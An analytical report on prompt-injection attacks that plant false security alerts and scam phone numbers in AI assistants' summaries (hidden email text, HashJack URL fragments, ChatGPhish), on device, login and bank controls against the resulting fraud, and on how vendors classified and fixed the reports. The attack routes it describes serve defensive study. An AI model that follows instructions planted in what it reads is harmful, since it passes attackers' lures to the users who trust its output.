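A passive mark stays beside the text, and the user has to notice and interpret it. Experience with browsers suggests that many won't. In *The URLephant in the Room*, Stark (2019) told security engineers that many people rarely notice the address bar and don't know how to use it to verify a website's identity. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, even a warning combined with "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose promoted books.

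Warnings that appear at the right moment have worked better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an assistant that sometimes tried to steer them. A separate program monitored the conversation with a real detector and gave warnings through an animated dog on the screen. One group had no help, two learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, and two got warnings as the tactics appeared. In one group of each pair, people also had to write a response.

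People without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who got timely warnings without having to respond followed 53.7%, the only significant reduction in any group. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%. Each group had about 30 people, which is too few to tell whether the writing made the warnings less effective, but the results give no sign that more effort from the user adds protection.

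The warnings changed people's decisions but didn't make them much better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never did, and the typical participant in every group flagged none. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' study, 75.3% of people felt able to spot the risks of AI, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A product team that counts only user reports might therefore conclude that a useful warning had failed.

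Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded more warnings that arrived in the middle of another task, and in which repeated warnings lost their effect, although changing their appearance slowed the decline. But they also cite research in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Li and colleagues recommend interrupting people only in a way that makes the warning easy to check.

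An assistant could follow this advice by marking sources without interrupting the user until they tap a phone number, open a link or copy a command. If the item came from a stranger, the product could pause and show a message in its own frame: "This number comes from an email by an unknown sender. Google did not provide it." A button could open the original email or show the company's number from a verified directory. Most people would see this message far less often than a warning from a filter that flagged every suspicious summary, and someone expecting a call from a new plumber could continue past it.

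No published study appears to have tested this design on a false alert in an assistant's answer. The design would also miss anyone who reads the number on a laptop and dials it on a phone, because there would be no tap for the assistant to detect.

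## Controls at the phone, the terminal, the login page and the bank

Once a user has read a phone number on a laptop and picked up a phone, the assistant's developer can do very little. The phone's maker, the operating system, the website where the user logs in and the bank can still act, because each handles part of what the user does next and can check that part without knowing who persuaded the user. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer even if it never learns that hidden text in an email led to it.

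These controls therefore also protect people from the older frauds, and they work regardless of how well the model resists injection. Their weakness is that each company knows about only one step of the attack, and people also have good reasons to call an unfamiliar number, run a new program or pay someone new.

### Pasted commands

Apple has the most direct control on pasted commands. Since macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Terminal can block a paste and show an alert headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, this can happen when the user doesn't regularly use Terminal and copied the text from somewhere like a website, a chat agent, or a messaging or email app. The user can still click "Paste Anyway". Separate alerts appear when macOS finds known malware in a command or script. Apple mentions no such button for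 these, only a way to report an error.

macOS can show the first alert without recognising the command, which helps if an assistant words the command differently for each victim. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), the alert's text also lists chat agents and phone calls among the ways scammers deliver instructions.

The Mac user in Huntress' investigation pasted a command about three months before this alert was available. The alert might not have helped, because Apple advises people to continue only if they are certain that the source is trustworthy, and someone who found the command on ChatGPT's own website could believe that it was. Apple's document doesn't include figures on how many people stop when they see the alert.

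People who use Terminal regularly don't get the first alert. They include administrators, whose passwords are the most valuable to attackers. In IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*, Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon warns that one administrator's leaked password can be enough to let ransomware in.

Windows has older and more scattered protections. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) describes a warning that Windows Terminal shows when pasted text contains a line break. A single-line command may not trigger the warning, and the user still has to suspect an attack. Browsers are stricter about their developer consoles, where a pasted script can take over whatever account is open on the page. Chromium and Firefox block pasting there by default until the user types a phrase to allow it.

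Administrators can switch off the Run dialog with a policy called NoRun, and Microsoft suggests doing so for people who don't need it. Attackers have already found other places to paste:

- In February 2026, a campaign told victims to press Windows+X and then I, which opens Windows Terminal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this got past detection aimed at the Run dialog.
- By September, a variant called TerminalFix was sending people to PowerShell or a command prompt, where scripts of several lines are more likely to run properly, according to Harper (2026), in *TerminalFix Attacks Use Fake CAPTCHAs To Secretly Hack Windows PCs*. It aimed to give the attacker lasting access to the victim's network through the infected computer.

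PowerShell's best-known restriction, its "execution policy", governs script files, so it doesn't apply to a command that someone pastes. An employer can run PowerShell in a constrained mode that removes many of the functions malware relies on. PowerShell also passes the decoded text of a command to the antivirus program just before running it, so encoding a command, as CloudSEK did, doesn't hide it at that point. Microsoft advises people to turn on cloud-based detection in its Defender antivirus and claims that this blocks most new threats, but that claim covers malware in general and isn't a measurement of the effect on ClickFix.

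Windows doesn't appear to have an alert like Apple's that depends on where the user copied the text, but Chrome now partly fills the gap. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the browser gained a warning in October 2026 for people who copy a malicious command. Chrome checks the text when the user copies it, so the warning should work whether they plan to paste it into the Run dialog, a terminal or PowerShell.

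The feature protects only people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional mode, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026). It also reduces their privacy. Chrome can send the contents of the clipboard to Google's servers for checking, according to Gangwar's *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (2026), and people copy passwords and private messages as well as commands. In a post reproduced as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, Google claims that Enhanced Protection makes people "ten times safer" from scams than the standard mode. This figure covers phishing, unwanted notifications and much else, so it doesn't measure how well the command warning works.

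### Phone calls and remote access

Phones and networks usually screen incoming calls, by labelling suspected scammers or asking unknown callers why they are calling. In callback phishing the victim makes the call, so this screening doesn't apply. A phone could check the dialled number against a list of known scam numbers, but if a fraudster plants a new number in each batch of emails, it often won't be on the list yet.

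Controls that work during the call are more promising. Google's 2025 post *Android Security* mentions an AI feature in its phone app designed to detect scams in real time. The post also introduces a narrower control that doesn't depend on what is said in the call. Android shows a warning if the user opens a participating banking app while sharing the phone's screen during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts.

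The user can then end the call and stop sharing with one tap. Anyone who wants to carry on has to wait 30 seconds, which Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says is meant to break the scammer's "spell" and the false sense of urgency. Google started with three UK banks, extended the feature to most major ones, and began a pilot in the US in December 2025. It says the UK pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Google's claim doesn't include how many people saw the warning and continued anyway, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

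Digital Watch's *Android adds new scam protection for phone calls* reports that during a call with an unknown contact, Android also blocks sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store) and stops the user from granting accessibility permissions or turning off Google's malware scanner. Accessibility permissions can let one app read the screen and press buttons in others, so a fraudster needs them to control the phone remotely. The sideloading block doesn't cover remote-support apps from the official store, and the user could hang up, change the setting and call back.

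On a computer, the most reliable limit is a list of approved programs. An employer can block every remote-access tool except the one its IT department uses. If that tool is ScreenConnect, which criminals also use, the rule has to check both the program's name and the server it connects to.

Since an update in January 2026, Windows password dialogs may ignore keystrokes sent through a screen-sharing or remote-control program. Microsoft (2026) warns administrators that this might disrupt their own support sessions. It may also prevent a fraudster connected to the computer from typing into those dialogs, but the victim can still type whatever the fraudster asks for on the computer's own keyboard.

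### Passwords and passkeys

A password is easy to steal over the phone because it works for anyone who knows it. A code sent by text message has the same weakness for the few minutes that it remains valid. A passkey replaces both with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private key. Logging in goes like this:

1. The website sends a random number, called a challenge.
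2. The browser adds the domain of the site that the user is really visiting.
3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge and the domain with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

A fraudster can't get a password from a user who has only a passkey, because the user doesn't know any secret that would work on another computer. The PIN unlocks the passkey only on a device that already has access to it. A convincing copy of the login page also fails, because its domain is different and the device has no passkey for that domain. Unlike almost every warning in this field, passkeys protect users who suspect nothing.

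Passkeys protect only the login, however. Many websites keep the password as an alternative, so a fraudster can ask the user for that instead. Websites without passwords still need a way to let people back in when they lose their devices. A fraudster can claim to have lost a phone, and the website then sends a recovery code to the real user, who reads it out to the fraudster. The website never asks for the passkey during this process. The fraudster can also talk the user through logging in and adding the fraudster's own address as a recovery address.

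Websites can make malicious account resets harder by delaying each reset for a few days and notifying every device already connected to the account. They could also require an existing passkey for any change to the recovery settings. The delay inconveniences users who really have lost their phones, so each website has to decide how long to make them wait.

A passkey protects the login, but a program installed on the user's computer can let an attacker into the account afterward. When the user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Malware can copy that cookie to another computer, and a fraudster with remote access can use the browser that is already open.

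### Payments

The best evidence is for payment controls, and most of it comes from the UK. When someone there enters a new payee's details, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name they typed with the name on the receiving account. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026), a consultation paper from July, reports that the service carries out more than two million checks a day and that over 99% of the firms that send payments through the main instant-payment system offer it.

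The paper repeats figures from Pay.UK, which operates the service. Since the launch, claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59%, and losses to "some types of fraud" by 20–40%. The paper doesn't explain how Pay.UK reached these figures, name the types of fraud or give a comparison group, so other changes over the same years may account for part of the fall. It also cites a payments company's estimate that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the names don't match. Most mismatches could still be innocent. For example, if a hypothetical one in 100,000 matching payments were fraudulent, one in 4,000 mismatched payments would be.

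This check can catch an altered invoice that no filter in the assistant would flag. If planted text replaces a supplier's account number with the attacker's, the clerk still enters the supplier's name, and the bank can compare it with its own record of who holds the account, which the assistant didn't have. The check wouldn't catch Gibney's altered amount, because the payment would still go to the right supplier. A fraudster talking to the victim can also supply the real name on the account and a story to explain it.

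The other control is to delay the payment. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed the payer's bank to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud by a third party led to it, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has issued guidance on when a bank may do this. The delay gives the bank time to talk to the customer, and the customer time to talk to someone other than the fraudster.

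In the same month, banks and other payment firms became liable for reimbursing eligible victims of authorised payment scams, in which the victim makes the transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in April to December 2023, a difference of £73 million a year.

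The evaluation used data from 23 firms that handle 95% of such payments, and counted scams by the date they happened. It included only scams that victims reported within six months, to compare the two periods fairly, so it provides little evidence about frauds that take longer to discover, such as false investments. It had no control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. The evaluators attribute at least part of the fall to the rule because fraud fell most at the firms that had the most beforehand. That pattern fits their explanation, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next even without a new rule.

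Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Scams using international payments increased. The evaluators couldn't establish that the rule caused the whole increase, but if it did, the extra £39 million a year would cancel just over half of the reduction.

The 21% reflects what happened when firms had to pay and could choose their own methods. It doesn't measure the effect of name checks or the law on delays, which Frontier Economics left out of its evaluation. Firms reported better monitoring, more specific warnings, payment holds, and specialist staff who talk to customers in the middle of a scam. One firm with little history of reimbursing victims told the evaluators that after it introduced several of these measures, its losses were about 50% lower than its own forecast.

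### One false warning, followed to the bank

Suppose an employee reads an email summary on a company laptop. The summary ends with a false warning that someone has stolen their password, followed by a number to call. They call it on their own phone. The "technician" who answers has them install a remote-access program on the laptop, then claims to find that the hacker has also reached their bank account. The technician tells them to move £4,000 to a "safe account" straight away to protect their savings.

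**The call.** A filter for incoming calls has nothing to check, because the employee placed the call. Android's banking warning doesn't appear, because the employee is sharing the laptop's screen, not the phone's. Software that analyses the conversation might detect the fraud, if the phone has it and the employee has turned it on.

The employee downloads an ordinary program from its maker's website, which doesn't trigger alerts about pasted commands. Antivirus software will probably allow the program. A list of approved programs would stop the attack at installation, at least on this laptop.

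**The login.** An employee who logs in to email with a passkey has no password to tell the technician. But the technician can already see an open browser with the email account logged in through the remote-access program. Even a perfect login check at the bank's website wouldn't stop the attack, because the employee logs in personally and the check would correctly confirm their identity.

When the employee makes the transfer, they enter their own name as the payee, because the technician has said that the safe account is in that name. The bank warns that the name doesn't match the account, but the technician says new accounts take a day to update. If the bank also finds the payment suspicious, because of the amount or the new payee, it can hold the money and phone the customer. This is the last good chance to stop the fraud, because little of the money comes back once it has gone. In Frontier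 Economics' data, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

The approved-program list and the bank's hold can stop the attack even if the employee is completely deceived. The warnings work only if people heed them while an expert on the line explains them away, so it would be a mistake to treat the warnings as independent. If each of three warnings stopped half of the remaining victims, 12 or 13 out of 100 would still lose their money, but 50 would lose it if half heeded the first warning and the other half ignored all three.

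### The remaining gaps

| Act | Control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting a command on a Mac | Terminal's paste alert, and a block on known malware | Regular Terminal users, "Paste Anyway", commands typed by hand |
| Pasting a command on Windows | NoRun policy, PowerShell limits, antivirus | Other places to paste, and malware that the antivirus doesn't recognise |
| Copying a command in Chrome | Warning in Enhanced Protection | Other browsers and email programs, or the mode turned off |
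| Calling a number | Scam detection during the call | Most call screening covers only incoming calls |
| Installing remote access | List of approved programs, Android's limits during calls | Legitimate tools on a computer with no such list |
| Reading out a password | Passkey | Passwords that still work, recovery codes, browsers already logged in |
| Sending money to a fraudster | Name check, delay, call from the bank | A coached victim, or a payment by a route with weaker checks |
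| Paying a real supplier the wrong amount | Comparison with the purchase order | The bank's name check passes |
| Any of these on a private device | Whatever the owner and manufacturer have turned on | The employer can't enforce settings or inspect the logs |

The last row affects most of the others because the phone and the bank account in the example both belong to the employee. On a personal phone, protection that is on by default, like Google's banking warning, is likely to reach far more people than protection they have to turn on in settings.

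### Passing on the assistant's warning

A gateway that receives the assistant's answer may have information that the phone and the bank lack, such as that a support number came from invisible text in a stranger's email. None of the products described above has a documented way to receive that information. Apple's paste alert comes closest, since it depends partly on whether the user copied the text from a chat agent's app, but it doesn't use any suspicion reported by the assistant. Semon has suggested that AI companies put a notice on shared conversations telling people not to run commands from them. That notice would stay on the conversation's page, so Terminal wouldn't receive it.

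Connecting the gateway's source tracing to warnings on the user's devices is therefore a proposal. When the gateway traces a phone number, command or account number in an answer to an untrusted source, it could add the item to a list on the user's own devices. If the user later dialled the number, the phone would show its source before connecting the call. The terminal could do the same for a command, and the banking app for an account number.

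The list would have to stay private, because it would reveal whom people write to and what they buy. Scrambling the phone numbers before sending them to a central server wouldn't be enough, because a computer can scramble all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches. Attackers could also abuse the list by hiding a bank's real number in thousands of emails, so that customers would get a warning when they called to report fraud. The phone would need a directory of verified numbers to override such entries. The employee in the example would get no warning unless they had linked their private phone to the assistant they use at work.

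## How vendors classify and fix these reports

Phone makers and banks can limit the damage from a false warning, but only the company that makes the assistant can change what its model reads and how its answers appear. That company often learns of an attack from an outside researcher and must decide whether the report describes a security flaw. The decision affects whether anyone fixes the problem and whether the public hears about it. Vendors have classified similar attacks very differently.

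### Three answers to HashJack

In the summer of 2025, Simonovich reported HashJack, which hides instructions after the # in a web address, to three companies.

Microsoft received the report on 20 August, confirmed the problem on 12 September and had a fix in Copilot for Edge by 27 October, 68 days after the report. It told Simonovich that it had also looked for variants and dealt with them.

Perplexity took longer, with 111 days between the first message and the final fix. Simonovich first wrote on 30 July but couldn't reach the company, so the report went through Bugcrowd, a firm that handles bug reports for other companies. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it couldn't identify a security impact. It reopened the case two days later, after Simonovich sent more scenarios, and then nothing happened for seven weeks. On 10 October Perplexity admitted it had mishandled the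 report, and the case was rated P1, or critical. The final fix came on 18 November.

The change from "not applicable" to "critical" may be related to data theft. Perplexity's Comet was the only product that sent account details to the attacker in the background, which is clearly a security problem. But Simonovich doesn't say which scenarios changed the reviewers' minds.

Google reproduced the behaviour within two days and decided that HashJack was not a vulnerability. The only bug it accepted, a low-severity one, was that links in Gemini's answers sometimes led straight to their destination instead of to a Google search. It then directed Simonovich to the team that handles abuse of its products. That team marked the second report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" two days after receiving it.

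In Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich said Google doesn't count misleading answers, or even harmful instructions, as security vulnerabilities because it considers the effect "social engineering" that breaks no security boundary. The case was still unresolved on 25 November 2025, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix since.

Simonovich also told Help Net Security that widespread attacks were unlikely, because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant something. This supports giving HashJack a low priority, but it doesn't settle whether HashJack is a security flaw.

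Anthropic had nothing to fix because Claude for Chrome can't directly access the part of a web address after the #. Its resistance to the attack therefore didn't depend on the model recognising a malicious instruction.

### CVE-2026-26133

Permiso reported its attack on Copilot's email summaries to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it five days later, began releasing fixes in February and finished on 11 March, 47 days after the report. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133. A CVE number is a public identifier that lets companies look up a flaw and check whether they run an affected version.

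GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a database copy of the record, includes Microsoft's description of the flaw as an "AI command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention false security alerts, although Permiso had demonstrated one. Microsoft usually names flaws after their consequences, so the title probably reflects Permiso's other finding, that Copilot could put the user's Teams messages into the attacker's link. Microsoft uses "spoofing" for flaws that let an attacker pose as someone else, and that word would have suited the alert.

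Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high. The score comes from CVSS, a standard formula that turns a handful of settings into numbers. Here the settings are that the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs no account and requires the user to do something. Its effect on confidentiality is high, its effect on integrity (whether data stays correct) is low, and it has no effect on availability. The calculation goes like this:

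Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0)] ≈ 4.22

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The three numbers subtracted from 1 in the first line stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The 0.62 in the second line is the setting for required user interaction, and it would be 0.85 if the attack needed no user. The two results add up to about 7.05, and the formula rounds up to 7.1. Changing one or two settings shows what matters most:

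| Settings | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As Microsoft recorded them | 7.1 | High |
| The same, with no user interaction needed | 8.2 | High |
| The same, with no leak of information | 4.3 | Medium |
| No leak, but a high effect on integrity | 6.5 | Medium |

The need for a user lowers the flaw's CVSS score by 1.1 points, while removing the leak would lower it by 2.8. A report about the false alert alone would therefore probably have received a medium rating, even if the alert led someone to lose their savings. CVSS measures damage to the software and its data, and has no setting for what a persuaded user does next. Its user interaction setting also doesn't distinguish between a user who only has to click "Summarize" and one who has to phone a stranger and read out a password.

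It isn't clear whether the fix stops false alerts. Permiso says Microsoft traced part of the problem to how certain apps displayed content and handled links. The record lists 20 products, nearly all of them phone or Mac apps. A fix that only made links safer would stop the leak of Teams messages but might still allow a false alert that contains a phone number. Microsoft may also have changed the model or its filters on its own servers, which wouldn't require users to update an app.

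The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no known exploitation of the flaw in March 2026. GCVE also shows a statistical estimate from November that put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.5%. Both are reassuring about attacks that leave technical traces, but a victim who called a phone number from a summary would be much less likely to appear in such data.

### ChatGPhish and the Gemini email

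Permiso had less success with OpenAI. On 29 April 2026 it reported ChatGPhish, an attack in which a web page plants a false alert with working links and images in ChatGPT's summary. The next day OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", saying it lacked the details needed to reproduce the attack. Permiso sent a longer report on 1 May, which was labelled "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report.

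The first report may have been partly to blame. Its title claimed XSS, an attack that runs the attacker's code inside someone else's website, but the research Permiso eventually published doesn't demonstrate one. The second report's title left out XSS and put data leakage first.

The "duplicate" label doesn't establish that OpenAI accepted the issue or planned to fix it. Permiso doesn't say who wrote the earlier report. Another researcher may have found the same flaw independently, or OpenAI may have merged Permiso's report with an earlier one from Permiso itself.

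Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published on 29 May. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) inferred from this timeline that OpenAI had not implemented a fix. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly since, and no one outside Permiso appears to have published a reproduction. OpenAI could have changed how the site displays links without announcing it, so ChatGPT's current behaviour is uncertain.

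Figueroa wrote on 10 July 2025 that the Gemini email attack still worked, although Google had published mitigations after similar attacks in 2024. A reporter for Startup Daily then reproduced it. Google said it was strengthening its defences (TechBriefly, 2025). It has since described several layers of protection for Gemini in Workspace, but has not given a date for fixing this attack.

The table counts the days from the researcher's first report.

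| Attack and product | Vendor's classification | Severity | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack, Gemini in Chrome | Intended behaviour | Low | No fix by 25 November 2025 |
| HashJack, Copilot in Edge | Confirmed issue | Not published | Fix after 68 days |
| HashJack, Comet | Not applicable, then accepted | Critical | Fix after 111 days |
| Email summaries, Copilot | Information disclosure | High (7.1) | Fix after 47 days |
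| ChatGPhish, ChatGPT | Not reproducible, not applicable, then duplicate | None given | No announced fix |
| Hidden email text, Gemini in Gmail | None published | None from Google (0DIN: moderate) | General defences, no date for a specific fix |

Vendors mostly responded better to reports that involved private data. Copilot could leak Teams messages and Comet could leak bank details, and both reports received high ratings and fixes. ChatGPhish leaked only technical details such as the user's IP address. But Microsoft fixed HashJack in Copilot in Edge even though Simonovich had seen no background leak there. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a leak from the habits of each company.

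Smaller developers have accepted such reports too. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on the open-source browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in an article made the browser's AI produce a misleading summary, which persuaded users to approve an authorization request. BrowserOS patched the vulnerability.

### What Google pays for

A bug bounty program pays outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. Its rules show what a company will treat as a flaw, and Google has published more detail than most companies.

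Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports excluded using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible. Over the next year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, that rate was similar to the rate across its other programmes.

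At that time, Google handled AI reports under its abuse programme. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a useful feature. Google usually responds to an abuse risk by keeping the feature and adding protections against large-scale misuse. This helps explain why Google called HashJack intended behaviour while also strengthening Gemini against planted text in email.

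On 6 October 2025, three days after it rejected the second HashJack report, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI. The top rewards depend on what the attack achieves:

| Result of the attack | Highest standard reward |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes to a victim's account or data ("rogue actions") | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | $5,000 |
| A misleading or harmful answer, with no qualifying effect | Nothing |

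Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000. The figure for phishing comes from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

Google defines "phishing enablement" narrowly, though the term sounds as if it would cover a false alert in a summary. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the attack must inject HTML code into a Google-branded site, the injection must persist and affect other users, the page must lack a warning about user-generated content, and the result must be convincing.

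The false Gmail warning would probably fail this test. It appears in a Google product and targets another user, but the user sees only plain text in a newly generated answer, with no injected HTML. An attack like ChatGPhish on a Google product would come closer to passing, because it puts working links and images on the page. Google might still not consider it persistent, because the answer exists only in one user's chat.

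Google's bug bounty programme covers some prompt injections, although several news reports say it excludes them all. According to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account or a connected product. Oddly, a researcher could earn up to $20,000 if hidden text in an email gets Gemini to alter the user's data, but would probably earn nothing if the same text gets Gemini to give the user a fraudster's phone number and the fraudster then takes over the whole account.

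Google wants people to report problems with content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

The exclusion appears to remain in place. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions new reward categories for AI features in Chrome, which might cover some browser attacks, but announces no reward for misleading answers. Google's 2026 bug bounty changes, which according to SecurityWeek cut some Chrome rewards by a factor of ten, concerned other kinds of bug.

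Microsoft's and OpenAI's decisions show only roughly which kinds of reports they accept. Microsoft accepted both attacks in the table, including the one without a background leak, so it seems more willing than Google to fix a misleading answer. OpenAI's three labels for ChatGPhish are consistent with a rule that excludes misleading content, but they could also have come from a reviewer who couldn't follow the first report and had already seen the second.

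### Content problem or security flaw

Two main arguments support Google's position. The first is that the attacker gains no access until the user agrees to help. The second is that, unlike a faulty access check, which a programmer can repair once, a false alert can be phrased in countless ways. If every phrasing earned a reward, researchers could keep submitting reworded versions of the same attack, and Google would learn little from each.

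The first argument would also rule out other attacks that depend on human mistakes, which security teams have always handled. Google pays for reports of phishing that relies on injected HTML, even though the victim has to type in the password. CVSS has a setting for attacks that need a user to act, which lowers the score but doesn't disqualify the flaw.

People who consider the false alert a security flaw point out that a stranger with no account at the company can make its product deliver a message of their choice, in the product's own format and beside an accurate summary. Permiso calls this a transfer of trust. A comparable browser bug would let a web page write its own text in the toolbar. Browser makers fix such bugs even though the page still has to persuade the user.

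It is unclear how much an attacker gains when a false alert comes from the assistant instead of an ordinary email. If people believed both equally readily, Google's 2023 rule against rewarding harms that other tools already allow would be a good reason to reject these reports. An experiment showing that people believe the assistant's alert much more readily would greatly strengthen the case for treating the reports as security flaws.

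The argument about endless variants is better, but it applies to the wording and not always to the route by which the wording arrives. HashJack could carry any message, but removing the URL fragment from the model's input stops all of them. Similarly, ChatGPT could make links from a summarised page unclickable, whatever the text around them. Developers can also largely close the route that uses invisible text in email. These fixes are ordinary software engineering and don't require anyone to judge whether a message is true.

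Other attacks can't be fixed this way. An assistant that summarises email has to read the visible text of emails, including Ahmed's forged threads, and a search assistant has to read web pages, including the ones with false airline numbers. Google's approach makes more sense for these attacks. The vendor can measure how often the model repeats false claims and try to lower the rate through training, but no single patch would let it close the case.

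A vendor could therefore sort these reports by whether it can remove the attacker's control without judging the content. Reports where it can do so deserve a case number, a deadline and a fix. By that standard, Google was wrong to close the HashJack report, although its low severity rating may have been reasonable. The rest belong with the model's other errors, and paying a reward for each new wording would achieve little.

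Feedback buttons are a weak substitute for bug reports in either case. Users who believe a false alert have no reason to report it, so a company that relies on user reports would hear mainly from the people least likely to be deceived. Even users who don't believe the alert may ignore it. Most participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment never flagged a suspicious reply.

### The EU AI Act

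Figueroa gives a legal reason to take these attacks more seriously, writing that under Annex III of the "proposed" EU AI Act, they count as manipulation that causes people to behave detrimentally and may trigger the obligations for high-risk systems.

The text of the Act doesn't support this. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, a year before Figueroa's report, so it was no longer a proposal. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The list doesn't include summarising email or manipulation as such. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote.

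An assistant that ranks job candidates could be high-risk because of the ranking, whether or not anyone had attacked it. Article 15 would then require its provider to make it resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden note in a CV that changes the ranking looks like such an attempt. The article would not cover the same note in an email to an ordinary inbox assistant.

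Manipulation appears in Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- A person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
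- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A false alert that leads someone to empty their bank account could meet the last three conditions. The first is harder to apply to Google, which didn't design Gemini to deceive anyone. The deception comes from the attacker, who probably doesn't "use" Gemini in the Act's sense. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, and a stranger who sends an email has no authority over the recipient's assistant. Even if a court applied Article 5, the result would be a ban on the practice, not the high-risk obligations that Figueroa mentions.
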